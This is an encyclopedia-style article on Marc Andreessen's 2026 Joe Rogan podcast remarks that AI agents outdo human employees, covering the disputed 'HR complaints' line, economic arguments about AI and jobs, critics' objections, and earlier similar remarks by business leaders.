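# Marc Andreessen's claim that AI is better than human workers

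## What Andreessen said on Joe Rogan's podcast

Marc Andreessen is an American software engineer and venture capitalist who became known for his work on web browsers and now invests heavily in artificial intelligence. On 19 May 2026 he appeared on *The Joe Rogan Experience*, the comedian's long-form interview podcast, and compared AI agents with human employees. An AI agent, which Andreessen calls a "bot", is a program built on a language model that carries out multi-step tasks using tools such as a code editor or a browser. He told Rogan that bots never get frustrated, drunk, sick or high. The exchange ended with the line that they never file HR complaints, which employees use to report harassment, discrimination, unpaid wages or danger to a personnel department. Headline writers soon turned the remark into a claim that AI is better than human workers, and critics on the left and the right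 thought it showed contempt for workers. Andreessen argues more broadly that agents make people more productive and will not cause mass unemployment.

### Andreessen and his firm

As a student in the early 1990s, Andreessen co-wrote Mosaic, the first widely used web browser. He then co-founded Netscape, a browser company that AOL bought in 1998 for $4.2 billion, and was an early investor in Facebook. Hagy (2023), in *Billionaire VC Marc Andreessen welcomes the symbiotic AI future*, cited a Forbes estimate that his fortune was $1.8 billion. He has also sat for years on the board of Meta, Facebook's parent company, according to *marc andreessen*, Masnick and Bode's collection of stories about him on the technology site Techdirt.

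His main business is Andreessen Horowitz, or a16z, the venture capital firm he founded with Ben Horowitz in 2009. A venture capital firm buys shares in young companies and profits if they grow. Hagy credits Andreessen with leading funding rounds for OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and several of the firm's other holdings relate to the subject of the Rogan interview. The page for a16z's *Marc Andreessen on AI Winters and Agent Breakthroughs* (2026) lists an investment announcement under his name for Cognition, which sells coding agents. In March 2026 the firm backed a $43 million round for Deeptune, which builds "training gyms" for AI agents, according to Fortune's page of articles about him, *Marc Andreessen*.

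The firm also spends on politics. Common Dreams, a progressive American news site, cited *New York Times* reporting that a16z gave $50 million to Leading the Future, a network of political committees that backs candidates of both parties who favour the AI industry. *Andreessen Horowitz is shaping AI policy* (Johnston, 2026) covers this kind of spending alongside a hostile survey of 18 of the firm's investments.

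Andreessen gains if employers buy agents, though that doesn't make him wrong about them. Investors call arguing for what you already own "talking your book". The interviewer in Stratechery's *An Interview with Marc Andreessen about AI* said he mostly doesn't interview venture capitalists because they tend to do this, but he made an exception for Andreessen because he has opinions about nearly everything.

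### How a programmer works with an agent

The chatbots of 2023 answered a question and then did nothing until the person typed again. A coding agent puts the same sort of language model in a loop. The programmer types a request in ordinary English, for example that customers should be able to reset their passwords by email. The model generates a first command, perhaps to search the project's files for the login page. Other software runs the command and feeds the output back to the model, which generates the next command. In this way the agent opens and edits files, runs the project's tests and, if a test fails, uses the error message to edit again. The loop stops when the tests pass or when the model generates a question that only the programmer can answer. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are well-known coding agents.

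The programmer describes what the code should do instead of typing it, waits for the agent to write it, then reviews the result and either accepts it or sends it back with corrections. A round can take several minutes, and a programmer with one agent has little to do in that time.

### The passage

The passage begins about two hours and thirteen minutes into episode 2501 and lasts about five minutes. Andreessen first described waiting on a single agent, which works alone and reports back roughly every ten minutes. He then said the "state of the art" in Silicon Valley is to run about 20 agents at once, so that one is always ready for feedback. An unsigned news report from that month, *Marc Andreessen*, quotes him as calling all 20 "as good as the best programmer in the world". He said programmers cannot go to sleep because the agents run around the clock. People in the industry have begun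 to call such a programmer an "AI vampire".

If each of 20 agents needs a look every ten minutes, a report arrives every thirty seconds on average, and few people can properly check a piece of software that quickly. Andreessen expects agents to manage other agents, which would take some of that load off the human. One agent would split a job into parts, start a separate agent on each part and assemble the results. He predicted that within a year people would commonly run between 10 and 20 bots, each managing a similar number of its own, for a total of 110 to 420 agents per person. Common Dreams also reports that he pictured a programmer overseeing "an org chart of bots" running into the thousands, which would take a third layer. At about the same time, Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, whose products agents run on, told investors that he foresaw billions of agents.

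Andreessen then compared the temperaments of human workers and bots. Suppose, he said, that you hire a designer to animate the artwork on Rogan's set. The designer spends two weeks on it. You tell him it is pretty good but you want it all in purple and green, so he spends another week on that. Then you tell him you prefer the old version. Andreessen said the designer "gets, like, pissed at you" because he has wasted his time, whereas a bot replies "No problem" and offers to "try it 12 more times if you want". If you tell the bot that its work is terrible and full of bugs, he said, it replies, "Oh, I'm so sorry. I'll go fix these."

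Part of the agent's advantage in this story is lower cost. The designer spent three weeks on versions that the client threw away, and if an agent can produce each version in minutes, a client can afford to be undecided. But Andreessen dwelt on the designer's anger, although by his own account the designer had reason to be angry, since the client's indecision caused the waste. An agent has no time of its own to lose, and it apologizes because its developers trained it to respond politely to complaints. It would generate the same apology whether or not the complaint was fair.

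Andreessen immediately added that a bot "never gets drunk, never gets sick, never gets high". Rogan said that it also never gets depressed over a girlfriend breaking up with it. The next item on the list was "Never files HR complaints".

The last item, filing an HR complaint, differs from drink, illness, drugs and heartbreak, which all make a person work less well for a while. An employee who files a complaint may be working perfectly well and is objecting to something a manager, a colleague or the company has done. This is why those four words drew more attention than the rest of the list, and why it matters who said them.

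### Who spoke the HR line

Common Dreams presents the exchange as a dialogue and attributes the HR line to Andreessen, as his reply to Rogan's joke about the girlfriend. The unsigned *Marc Andreessen* report also attributes it to him, "amid laughter", but omits Rogan's interjection and so does not show who spoke when. In an automatic transcript of the episode, which does not name the speakers, the HR line directly follows the remark about the girlfriend, as if one person had said both, and "Right. Right." comes next. If those words are Andreessen's, as they seem to be, Rogan may have said the HR line and Andreessen agreed with it.

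Andreessen undoubtedly told the story of the designer and began the list of things that a bot never does, but it is unclear whether he finished the list himself or agreed when Rogan finished it. Two news reports are better evidence than an automatic transcript, because transcription software often joins the words of two people who talk over each other. However, neither report explains how its writer told the voices apart, and retellings that copy the reports add no further support.

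Tone is harder to recover because ordinary transcripts omit details such as pauses, false starts and laughter. *AI Spontaneities?*, a post on the linguistics blog Language Log, makes this point using the Rogan interview as its example. The quotations in circulation also show signs of tidying. Common Dreams kept several of Andreessen's uses of "like" and "you know" in the bot's imagined answer, while the unsigned report dropped them. The laughter suggests that both men took the end of the list as banter, but the joke came at the end of an argument that Andreessen had been making in earnest, and it depends on the same comparison as the story of the designer.

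### What the remark covered

Andreessen said armies of bots would start with coders, and "then it's going to be every other job". He named writers, who he said are already using them, and then lawyers and doctors. He said every lawyer and every doctor "is going to have it", so in the future he described, these professionals still have jobs and agents work under them. He called the technology a "universal basic superpower", a play on universal basic income, the proposal that the state should pay everyone a regular sum.

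Andreessen did not say in the passage that firms should dismiss their staff. Common Dreams wrote that he "seemed to suggest" that human workers were an expendable nuisance, and that wording indicates that this was the reporter's inference. His firm, a16z, re-released the interview on its own podcast on 20 May as Andreessen and Rogan's *Marc Andreessen on AI, California, and the Future of America* (2026). The firm's summary instead describes him as presenting AI "less as replacement technology" than as a layer of added ability for individuals.

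What he said still gives the inference some support. The lawyer with a team of agents keeps a job, but the designer in the story may not get one, because Andreessen presented a choice between hiring a person and using a bot, and every detail favoured the bot. He gave both examples within the same five minutes and did not explain how they fit together.

### Earlier remarks in the same vein

Andreessen had praised AI in nearly these terms before. In September 2023, on *Marc Andreessen*, an episode of the neurobiologist Andrew Huberman's podcast Huberman Lab, he described an AI companion that would stay with a person from childhood. It might sit in a pendant or speak through bone conduction, which carries sound to the inner ear through the skull, and it could serve as therapist, coach, mentor or friend. In the words that Hagy reported, he said such a companion is "never gonna be resentful" and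 "never going to go on vacation". It would not judge its owner or be upset when the owner ignored its advice.

In both 2023 and 2026, Andreessen listed things that AI never does. In 2023 he was comparing it with a friend or adviser, whose judgement and absences a user might find painful. By 2026 he was comparing it with an employee, whose sick days and right to complain the law protects in many places. The remark had passed as an optimistic prediction about companionship, but it sounded harsher when it was about staff.

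In November 2024, Andreessen had also told people on X to leave their full self "at home where it belongs" and behave like professionals, Fortune (2024) reported. He was responding to a post against the advice to "bring your full self" everywhere. On that view, a good employee already keeps moods out of the office, and the bot from the Rogan interview meets the standard because it has no moods.

### How the remark spread

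The timing helped the claim spread. The day after the episode, Meta, on whose board Andreessen had sat for years, cut 8,000 jobs, and the software company Intuit announced that it would cut about 17% of its workforce. Common Dreams put both cuts near the top of its story, ahead of Andreessen's remarks to Rogan. The story then appeared on other sites, including that of the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC, which ran the same text under a headline in which a "GOP billionaire" brags that AI is "better than human workers".

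The phrase "better than humans" comes from headline writers. The closest claim in the reported passage is that each bot equals the best programmer in the world. That claim concerns skill in one trade, whereas the list concerns dependability and compliance. TelecomLive's *Marc Andreessen says AI coding Agents are better than humans* and TECH4SSD's newsletter item *Marc Andreessen Says AI Coders Beat Humans* both combined the two. The newsletter item also attributes to him the statement that AI coders "don't quit for competitors", which is not in the passage. Even the more careful report now circulates as a repost with no byline or named outlet, which makes it hard to trace to its original writer.

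By early June, coverage had moved to another of his claims from the interview. Hale (2026), in *We crossed that about 3 months ago*, led with Andreessen's statement that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across nearly all intellectual work, had already arrived. Andreessen does not appear to have answered the criticism of the HR line or clarified who said it. In a later interview, *Marc Andreessen on AI Technology and the Future of Humanity*, which a16z posted on 25 June, he returned to his usual themes of optimism and abundance.

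## Andreessen's case that AI makes workers more valuable

Andreessen's praise of bots is part of an optimistic theory about jobs. He thinks a person who directs a team of agents can produce far more than the same person working alone, so employers will want more such people and pay them better. He described this to Rogan as a "universal basic superpower." George (2026), one of his partners at a16z, had published a long version of the theory, *The “AI Job Apocalypse” Is a Complete Fantasy*, two weeks before the interview. George accepted that AI will eliminate some jobs but denied that permanent mass unemployment will follow. He noted that Andreessen had written about this before and called his own essay a refresh.

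### Cheaper code and the people who direct it

The argument starts with work that nobody does because it costs too much. A small clinic would like a booking system that fits its own rota, but a programmer would cost more than the system could save. If agents cut the price of software by three quarters, the clinic orders the system, and so do thousands of similar businesses. Rampell's *Input Coffee, Output Code* (2024), written for a16z, made a similar point about work that comes in bursts. Lenders wanted many more mortgage brokers when interest rates fell in 2021 and far fewer when rates rose again, and an airline may need tens of thousands of trained support staff for one bad week. People take months or years to learn such jobs, whereas an agent can start at once and stop when the rush is over.

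Somebody still has to find out what the clinic needs, divide the job among agents and check the result before patients rely on it. Andreessen argues that people move into this directing role, and that an hour of their time becomes more valuable because more work gets done in it. There is some sign of this move. Raymond and Dillon (2026), in *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand*, studied 5,414 multinational firms, many of which adopted the coding assistant GitHub Copilot, and found that adopters shifted their demand towards experienced staff and towards jobs that combine some coding with wider design work. But firms that adopted Copilot because a scheduled contract review fell due also cut their quarterly technical hiring by 29% after a year, mostly by hiring fewer junior coders. For Andreessen's theory to work, newcomers need some other way to gain experience.

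Andreessen also expects AI to supply the labour that many rich countries will lack as their populations age and eventually shrink. Suppose a country goes from three workers per retired person to two. The output of three workers used to support four people, and the output of two now has to support three, so each worker must produce 12.5% more to keep output per head steady. That is a good reason to want the technology, but 12.5% is small compared with the gains Andreessen expects for a programmer with 20 agents, so an ageing population could absorb only a little of the labour that such gains would free. An older country also needs more nursing and home care, which a coding agent can't provide. George hopes that AI will make capable robots possible, which would help, but for now that is a forecast.

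### The lump-of-labour fallacy

The lump-of-labour fallacy is the mistaken belief that an economy has a fixed amount of work, so people lose whatever work a machine takes over. In fact, when a machine makes a product cheaper, customers buy more of it or spend the savings on something else, and either way their spending creates work. George thinks predictions of an AI "job apocalypse" repeat this error. His favourite example is John Maynard Keynes, who predicted almost a century ago that automation would bring a 15-hour working week. Machines did save the labour, but people used most of the time to produce other things they wanted.

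George supports this with several cases from American history. Early in the twentieth century, before tractors spread, about a third of American workers were in farming. By 2017 the share was about 2%, while farm output had almost tripled. Factories, shops, offices and hospitals took on the workers that farms no longer needed, so the country did not end up with a third of its workers unemployed. Cheaper food did not save the farm jobs, because people can eat only so much and farm productivity grew faster than demand.

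Electrification went differently. At the start of the 20th century, only 5% of American factories ran their machines on electricity, but by 1930 it supplied almost 80% of manufacturing power. Factory owners replaced the old system of shafts and belts with a separate motor for each machine, then reorganized the work around the new layout. Labour productivity grew twice as fast for decades. Cars became cheaper, and the car industry hired more people because many more households could afford one.

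George writes that the spreadsheet programs VisiCalc and Excel caused an "explosion of bookkeepers", but by his own figures the country lost about 1 million bookkeepers and gained about 1.5 million financial analysts. That is a net gain of about half a million jobs, though the bookkeepers who lost their jobs didn't necessarily become analysts, since that job requires different training.

He also takes an example from Ernie Tedeschi, an economist at the payments company Stripe. Travel agencies employ about half as many people as in 2000, almost certainly because customers can now book online. Over the same period, average weekly pay at the agencies rose from 87% of the overall average to 99%. George concludes that the remaining agents are doing better than ever and that the others found work elsewhere, since the share of the population in work has barely changed after adjusting for age. But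 the pay figure covers only those who stayed, and part of the rise may be due to the worst-paid agents leaving.

These cases are good evidence that an economy can keep employing people while its machines improve. They are less reassuring for programmers, because jobs declined for farmhands, bookkeepers and travel agents. Jobs for car workers grew, at least for some decades. Whether programmers fare like car workers or like the others depends on how much more software people buy when it gets cheaper.

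### How many programmers cheaper software needs

Economists measure this response with the price elasticity of demand, or e, which is the percentage by which the quantity bought rises when the price falls by 1%. Suppose agents let each programmer produce A times as much software, programmers' pay is the only cost of making it, and competition forces sellers to pass on the whole saving. The price then falls to 1/A of its old level. If e is the same at every price, customers buy A^e times as much software. Each programmer makes A times as much, so the number of programmers needed is multiplied by A^e ÷ A, or A^(e−1).

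With A = 4, the price falls to a quarter. If e is 0.5, customers buy twice as much software, and half the programmers can produce it. If e is 1, they buy four times as much, and the number of programmers stays the same. If e is 1.5, they buy eight times as much, and the industry needs twice as many programmers. The table also shows A = 20, which is roughly what Andreessen described if each of a programmer's 20 agents does the work of one person.

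| Price elasticity (e) | Programmers needed if A = 4 | Programmers needed if A = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 times as many | 0.22 times as many |
| 1 | No change | No change |
| 1.5 | 2 times as many | 4.5 times as many |

Better agents therefore have a larger effect on the number of programming jobs, but the elasticity determines whether that number rises or falls. Every improvement reduces it if e is below 1 and increases it if e is above 1. Someone who agrees with Andreessen about how good the agents are, but thinks e is 0.5, could still expect four fifths of programmers to lose their jobs.

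Programmers fare worse if sellers keep part of the saving as profit or spend it on computing power, because elastic demand protects jobs only if enough of the saving reaches customers. If programmers become four times as productive but the price of software only halves, customers buy about 2.8 times as much software when e is 1.5. The industry then needs only 71% as many programmers as before.

Estimates of e for software are rough. For *The AI jobs transition framework*, a report for OpenAI, Richmond (2026) had a language model read descriptions of some 900 occupations and estimate how much more of each occupation's output customers would want within two to three years of a 10% price cut. The estimated elasticity for software developers was among the highest, while the estimates for home health aides (0.8) and teachers (0.3 to 0.45) were below 1. Axios' *New AI jobs risk paper posits less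 doom and gloom* (2026) reported that developers were in the 12% of jobs that could grow because of AI. But Richmond calls these elasticities proxies, because the model generated them without data on how customers responded to actual prices. She also allows that AI could make some output so cheap and abundant that employment falls even where demand is elastic. A later OpenAI page on the framework lists software developers among the jobs likely to reorganize, a group in which Richmond said employment may decline.

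Historical data give a more encouraging estimate of e. Bessen (2026), in *Why AI hasn’t killed software developer jobs*, found that American software output per developer rose by 150% between 2003 and 2025, or a little over 4% a year. Total output, adjusted for prices, grew by about 9.3% a year. If prices fell in step with productivity and lower prices explained all the extra demand, e would be slightly above 2, and a fourfold gain in productivity would more than quadruple the number of programmers. That estimate of e is probably too high, because smartphones, the spread of the internet and general economic growth would have increased demand for software even at constant prices.

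Elasticity can also change, and Bessen gives cloth as an example. Nineteenth-century machines removed most of the labour from making cloth, its price collapsed, and people bought so much more that textile employment grew for over a century. By the middle of the twentieth century, people already had plenty of clothes, and further price cuts no longer raised sales much. George concedes in a footnote that demand for some goods is limited, since few households want a third car, but he finds it absurd to think the world is near the limit of its demand for thinking. He says there is plenty left to do in robotics, space and biotechnology.

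He may be right about thinking in general, but demand for programming could still reach a ceiling sooner. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, found moderately more new apps on four large app marketplaces since AI coding tools arrived, but no increase in total app use. People have limited time to spend on their phones. Much business software never appears in an app store, so this is weak evidence about demand for software as a whole. Crane and Soto (2026), in *AI and Coder Employment*, found that the number of American coders has kept growing since ChatGPT appeared, though much more slowly than before. If AI caused the slowdown, this growth fits an elasticity near or somewhat above 1 better than a much higher one.

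### Whether bots can be better without costing jobs

Andreessen says both that bots outdo people and that people will keep their jobs. The two claims are compatible as long as each piece of work still takes some human time. Even if an agent writes code better than any programmer, a firm that wants ten times as much code may need more programmers to specify and check it. The formula above relies on this, because one of its factors is the human time that goes into each unit of software. If that time falls to zero, firms won't need programmers, however much demand for software grows.

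*The Economics of Superabundant AI* (Garicano, 2025) uses radiology to show what happens while people remain necessary. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists, and by the following year some programs were outperforming radiologists on benchmarks. Demand for radiologists and their pay have since reached record levels. Scans in real hospitals vary more than those in the tests, and somebody has to take legal responsibility for the diagnosis, so each case still needs a doctor. Garicano also models a whole economy of this kind. If computing power is plentiful but every task needs some human work, then human time is the only scarce input, everyone has work and all the income goes to labour. Pay also becomes more equal, because deep expertise adds less when everyone has an expert machine. This is close to what Andreessen means by a universal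 superpower.

But he also praises bots for needing so little human time. They work through the night, and he expects them soon to manage other bots. Each step reduces the human share of the work, which need not reduce the number of jobs as long as demand for the work grows faster than the human share shrinks. He has not explained why this would stop before bots can direct other bots as well as people can. Regulation may keep lawyers and doctors in charge of their bots for a long time, but most programmers have no licensing laws to protect them.

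### Korinek's objection

The economist Anton Korinek considers the case where the process doesn't stop. In the *New York Times* round table *What if labor becomes unnecessary* (2026), he agreed that new jobs will emerge, as they always have, but expected machines to learn them faster and do them more cheaply. This objection doesn't rely on the lump-of-labour fallacy, because Korinek can grant that human wants are unlimited and that the amount of work will grow enormously. He doubts that employers will need people to do that work.

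In the lecture *The economics of transformative AI*, Korinek explained why history might mislead here. Before the Industrial Revolution, land was scarce and most workers earned barely enough to live on. Then machines multiplied faster than people did, which made workers scarce, and living standards in rich countries rose about twentyfold. If a company can add labour by switching on another server farm or building another robot, workers are no longer scarce. Competition then pushes wages down towards the cost of a machine that does the same job, because employers will not pay a person much more than that. Korinek says no economic law makes new technology create jobs, and that it did so for two centuries because the supply of workers limited production.

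He also thinks counting jobs is the wrong test in the long run. Most adults need to work, so when demand for labour falls they eventually accept lower pay, and employment may end up about the same. If so, Andreessen could be right that AI will not cause mass unemployment but wrong that it will make workers more valuable.

Rising wages in the next few years wouldn't refute Korinek either. In a simulation he built with a co-author, automation at first raises wages, because machines take over some tasks and make people more productive at the rest. Wages keep rising until machines do about 80% of tasks, and then they collapse. He stresses that the threshold depends on the numbers he chose. Still, the model shows that his theory and Andreessen's can both predict rising wages for years before their predictions diverge. In a survey of the debate for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, Tawil put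 Andreessen among "the excited" and Korinek among "the alarmed". He wrote that such groups disagree about how soon AI will do many tasks reliably, and how strongly and quickly new jobs will appear.

### Comparative advantage and its limits

The best reply to Korinek is meant to hold even if a machine is better than people at everything. The economics writer Noah Smith makes it in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, a 2024 Noahpinion essay that he republished with clarifications in 2026. His argument rests on comparative advantage, the principle that each producer should do the work that requires it to give up the least. Smith gives the example of a venture capitalist named "Marc" who types faster than his secretary but hires the secretary anyway, because typing would take time away from making deals.

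Computing power may be limited in the same way as Marc's time. In Smith's example, one unit of computing power can produce $1,000 of value in an hour as a doctor or $2,000 as an electrical engineer, while a human doctor produces $200. Using the machine for engineering and the human for medicine produces $2,200 in total, whereas using the machine for medicine produces $1,000 and gives up $2,000 of engineering. The human doctor therefore keeps the job despite being five times worse at it, and patients may pay well in a society that AI has made very rich.

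The reply depends on computing power staying scarce. Suppose there is so much of it that all the valuable engineering is done and another unit of computing power rents for $50. A patient can now buy $1,000 of machine care for $50, so a human doctor who provides a fifth as much can charge no more than about $10. The doctor still has a comparative advantage in medicine and could find work at that price, but the income would not cover the doctor's rent. *On comparative advantage and AGI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues more generally that comparative advantage does not guarantee enough jobs for everyone who wants one or a wage above any particular level.

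Smith answers that a richer world keeps finding new uses for AI, which bid up the price of computing however much of it there is. He adds that the cost of a chip factory doubles about every four years, so supply cannot expand as easily as people assume. He worries instead about resources that machines and people both need. Horses kept their comparative advantage in pulling things after the car arrived, but the land and care they needed were worth more in other uses, and their numbers collapsed. If data centres could turn unlimited energy into more AI, their owners might outbid households for power and even food. He now suggests that governments may have to limit how much land and energy data centres use, and says he never meant that good jobs were guaranteed.

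In Garicano's model, AI would replace people as machines replaced horses only if three conditions held at once: AI can work without a person, there is more computing power than useful tasks for it, and new tasks cost too much to create. Creating a task means turning a messy need into something an AI can attempt, with the right data, a way to check the answer and someone willing to pay. Suppose a solved task is worth $100 and AI solves 80% of the tasks it attempts, so an attempt is worth $80 on average. If preparing a task costs $20, firms keep creating tasks until they have used up the spare computing power, which then rents for $60 per attempt. Human time also keeps its value, because it saves expensive computing. If preparation costs $80 or more, firms stop creating tasks, spare computing power becomes free and people who know less than the AI lose their jobs.

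This supports Andreessen's case more than the lump-of-labour argument does, because it explains why people might keep their value even alongside autonomous machines. It also makes his conclusion depend on the supply of computing power, which AI companies and their investors are working to expand.

### The firm's financial interest

a16z gains when employers buy agents, and it also has a stake in what the public believes about jobs. Lichtenberg (2026), in *The AI job apocalypse is ‘unhelpful marketing, bad economics and worse history’*, wrote that a public which sees AI as a job-killer will press for regulation and slow the sales of companies in which the firm has invested billions. The firm makes a different pitch about labour when it writes about investment. In his essay, subtitled "How AI Will Turn Capital into Labor", Rampell compared the roughly $300 billion a year that businesses spend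 on software with the many trillions they spend on white-collar pay, and invited founders to go after the larger sum. He denied that this meant the end of white-collar work, and both of the firm's messages could be true if demand is elastic. But a start-up that earns its revenue from existing payrolls is replacing somebody's wages, at least at first.

Even so, a16z's investments don't change the result of the elasticity formula, and anyone can check how many Americans worked on farms in 1910. People without those investments, including Bessen and the newspaper columnist Ezra Klein, have reached similar conclusions. Klein's *Why the AI job apocalypse (probably) won't happen* also concludes that mass unemployment is unlikely. Nor does a financial interest in AI reliably predict someone's view. Tawil's alarmed group includes Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, who run Anthropic and OpenAI and have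 at least as much to gain from AI as Andreessen does.

The financial interest matters more for the parts of the case that readers must take on trust, such as the choice of historical examples and the confidence of the forecast. George discussed the examples of the farm and the factory prominently but put the limits of demand in a footnote. Lichtenberg mainly complained that a16z said little about who would suffer if it was wrong. An investor who is too optimistic about jobs may lose some money or none, while workers who lose their jobs would depend on a safety net not designed for so many people.

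## The critics' case: contempt for workers, and who gets the gains

Most critics of the Rogan interview did not dispute Andreessen's forecast for jobs. Some thought he was treating ordinary human troubles as faults in a worker. Others heard a joke at the expense of people who report sexual harassment. Ro Khanna, a Democrat who represents part of Silicon Valley in Congress, was more concerned with who would get the money that AI agents make or save. Someone could find the joke harmless and still agree with Khanna about the money, or expect everyone to keep a job and still dislike how Andreessen talked about employees.

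### Illness, grief and grievance

Common Dreams quoted at length from a software developer who writes on Substack as Scarlet. She seems to have written the passage about her own bosses before the podcast, and she thought Andreessen's comments summed up their attitude. She wrote that these managers had come to believe they no longer needed programmers, or that each programmer should now produce ten times as much code. They saw requests for better pay, hours or conditions as a nuisance. They dreamed of a business that buys tokens (the small chunks of text AI companies use to measure and charge for usage) instead of hours of labour. Agents, she wrote, don't get sick or "fall pregnant", don't need weekends off, and can't strike.

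Her examples make the objection clearer than Andreessen's do. An employer may fairly dismiss someone for being drunk at work, but everybody falls ill or grieves at some point, and an employee who complains may be right. Lumping these together means judging people only by how little trouble they give their employer.

Under American law, a firm with 15 or more staff may not turn down an applicant because she is pregnant or once reported discrimination, and most private employers may not punish staff for organizing a union. But no law stops a firm from buying software for the reason that software does none of these things. If AI agents can do the work, a firm can avoid its duties to employees by employing fewer people, without treating any applicant unlawfully. That is a practical reason to worry about Andreessen's comparison, whatever he feels about workers.

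Still, a person can admire a reliable machine without despising people. A farmer who buys a tractor because it doesn't tire may respect his farmhands, and a patient who needs an answer at three in the morning is better off with a system that doesn't sleep. Much of Andreessen's list can be read this way. The story of the designer is harder to excuse, because it presents justified anger as a drawback of hiring people.

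On the right, the commentator James Lindsay said he was getting "really sick of anti-human tech weirdos leading anything". He was objecting to the values of the people in charge, and one can share that objection without wanting stronger unions or higher wages. A conservative who dislikes labour regulation may still think that an economy should accommodate family, illness and heartbreak as parts of a normal life.

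### HR complaints and harassment

Common Dreams also reported that the words "HR complaints" alarmed people who remembered the many sexual harassment scandals in Silicon Valley and venture capital, where men hold most of the power. In the best-known case, Susan Fowler, a former Uber engineer, published a blog post in February 2017 about her year at the company. She wrote that soon after she joined, her new manager propositioned her in the company's chat system, and she sent screenshots to HR. HR told her that this was his first offence and that the company did not want to punish a high performer. She later met other women who had reported the same man. Uber then hired outside lawyers to investigate and dismissed more than 20 employees. Its chief executive, Travis Kalanick, resigned that June.

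For an employee in Fowler's position, an HR complaint is usually the first formal step. In 1998 the US Supreme Court ruled that an employer can sometimes defeat a lawsuit over a supervisor's harassment by showing that the victim unreasonably failed to use the company's complaint procedure. So employees have to complain to protect their legal position, even if they expect HR to side with the manager. They may well be discouraged from doing so if a leading investor, who helps choose and advise the heads of technology companies, treats complaints as one more annoying thing about staff.

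Neither man mentioned harassment, and nothing in the exchange suggests they had it in mind. HR departments also deal with quarrels about desks and holiday dates, and some complaints are petty or false. An agent's failure to complain also harms no victim, since nobody can harass a program in the legal sense. The objection is therefore stronger as a criticism of Andreessen's carelessness than as evidence that he wants to silence anyone. He chose, or agreed with, an example that includes some of the most serious things an employee can report, and gave no sign of noticing.

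### Who collects the gains

Khanna's objection does not depend on the joke. In a June interview with Krugman (2026), *Catching Up With Ro Khanna*, he said that AI had so far enriched "tech lords and tech billionaires" while ordinary Americans grew anxious. He said the average tech worker had not shared in the gains either.

The argument does not depend on mass unemployment. Suppose a firm pays a programmer $150,000 a year, and agents raise the value of what she produces from $200,000 to $400,000. If thousands of other programmers could do the same with the same agents, the firm does not need to raise her pay. The extra $200,000 goes to customers through lower prices, to the firm's owners, and to the company that sells the agents. She gets a share only if employers have to compete for people who direct agents well, or if she can bargain for it.

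Andreessen expects employers to compete, but Khanna doesn't want to rely on that. Khanna told Krugman that employees should have a say in layoffs and be able to negotiate over AI profits and time off. He also wants humans to stay involved in some work, including trucking and decisions about people's health care or finances.

His evidence for what is already happening is mixed. He said Stanford students used to expect 10 or 15 job offers before finishing their final year and are now lucky to get a good one. He also pointed to layoffs in his district, but acknowledged that technology executives blame overhiring during the pandemic, and said he did not know of studies tying the whole decline to AI. The billionaires' new wealth is real, but much of it is in shares priced on profits that investors expect later, so it does not show that workers have lost the same amount.

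### What can be said in Andreessen's defence

The HR line was one of a series of jokes on a comedian's podcast, and Rogan may have said it. The two men were talking about software, and Andreessen's larger point was that ordinary people would each get a team of capable helpers. The client in his story could be an individual who could never pay a designer for three weeks but could now get an animated screen for a small studio. On this reading, the list describes how pleasant workers will find having their own bots.

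The HR line fits that reading badly. Someone who commissions a freelance designer has no HR department, and neither does a programmer running 20 bots from a bedroom. Only someone who employs staff has HR complaints to avoid. So the joke takes the employer's point of view, even though the argument around it is supposed to be about empowering workers.

That is still weak evidence of what Andreessen thinks of employees. People say careless things in long, friendly conversations, and a listener would learn more about how he would treat staff from the companies he helps to run. The critics don't need the HR line, because they can still cite the designer's anger, which Andreessen described in earnest, and Khanna can still ask his question about the money.

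### Earlier versions of the line

Other business leaders had made similar comparisons between machines and staff. In March 2016 Andrew Puzder, who ran the company behind the burger chains Carl's Jr. and Hardee's, told Business Insider why he was interested in automated restaurants. Machines are always polite, he said, they never take a vacation or show up late, and there is never "an age, sex, or race discrimination case". This is the closest precedent for the HR line, but more explicit, because Puzder named discrimination cases as something he would be glad to avoid. He also argued that if government makes labour more expensive, for example by raising the minimum wage, restaurants will use less of it.

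In December 2016 Donald Trump chose Puzder as labour secretary, and his opponents quoted the interview as proof that he was unfit for the job. He withdrew in February 2017 after several Republican senators declined to support him. By then he had also admitted employing a housekeeper who was not authorized to work in the United States, so the remark probably hurt him but may not have been the deciding factor. He later became Trump's ambassador to the European Union.

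Artisan, a San Francisco start-up that sells AI sales agents, used the comparison in its advertising. In late 2024 it put up billboards that read "Stop Hiring Humans", and others saying its agents would not complain about work-life balance. Its chief executive, Jaspar Carmichael-Jack, told the news site SFGATE that the adverts were somewhat dystopian and that the company wanted to attract attention. The adverts angered many people, which made the company better known. In April 2025 TechCrunch reported that Artisan had raised $25 million and was still hiring humans.

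Bill Winters, the chief executive of the bank Standard Chartered, got into trouble on the same day as Andreessen. At an investor event in Hong Kong on 19 May 2026, while the bank was announcing large job cuts, he said it was replacing "lower-value human capital" with financial and investment capital. *AI Exacerbates Workplace Woes* (2026), a column in the left-leaning *Oklahoma Observer*, puts his words next to the Rogan exchange as examples of the same arrogance. The column also includes the start of his sentence, in which he said the plan was not cost-cutting.

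The next day Winters told staff in a memo that the remarks had been taken "out of context", according to Alliance News' *Standard Chartered CEO Winters says AI comments taken "out of context"* (2026). The criticism continued, and on 22 May he apologized on LinkedIn for his "choice of words", as Mothership's *StanChart CEO says sorry for ‘lower-value human capital’ phrase* (2026) reported. Reuters' *StanChart CEO apologises for 'upset caused' by AI comments* (2026) noted that he did not retract the remarks.

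Only Winters apologized within days. He most needed the goodwill of the people he had described, because they worked for him. Puzder was talking to a business audience about restaurants he might build. Artisan was selling to employers and meant to cause offence. Andreessen's income depends on founders and investors, few of whom are likely to leave him over a joke about HR. None of them dropped plans to automate because of the outcry.

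### Khanna's and Casar's plans to tax AI

Khanna responded to the Rogan interview by saying that Washington should "tax agentic AI more than workers". In February, he and Senator Bernie Sanders had already presented a seven-point AI agenda that would shift taxes from labour to capital (Angelo, 2026, *Ro Khanna blames ‘clueless’ boomers for Gen Z booing AI*). On 17 May, two days before the podcast, he gave a graduation speech at Suffolk University in Boston. He told Krugman that the tax on AI got more applause than almost anything else in the speech, although he had nearly left it out as too political.

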